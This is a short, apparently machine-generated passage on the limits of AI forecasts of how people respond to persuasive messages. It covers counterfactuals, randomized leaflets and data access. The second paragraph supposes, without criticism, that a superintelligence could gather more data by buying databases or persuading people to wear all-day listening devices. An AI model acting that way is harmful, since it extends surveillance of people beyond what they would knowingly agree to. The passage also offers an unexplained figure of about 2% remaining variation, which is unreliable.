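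Another limit is that no predictor can observe how one person would have responded to two different messages at the same moment. This limit matters less as forecasts improve. Suppose an AI forecasts how each person would respond to two leaflets, a coin flip decides which leaflet each person gets, and the forecasts for the leaflets they receive turn out to be right. The coin could just as easily have picked the other leaflet, so we would have good reason to trust the AI's forecasts for that one too.

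It's hard to say whether the limits on data are permanent or temporary. A superintelligence can't deduce a conversation that left no trace in its records, but it could ask about it, buy access to another database, or persuade people to wear a device that listens all day. How much it could learn would depend partly on what people agreed to share and what the law let companies collect. Near-perfect forecasts would still have to leave only about 2% of the variation in people's responses unexplained. No experiment has yet measured how much would remain unexplained if a forecaster could observe someone completely up to the moment they replied.
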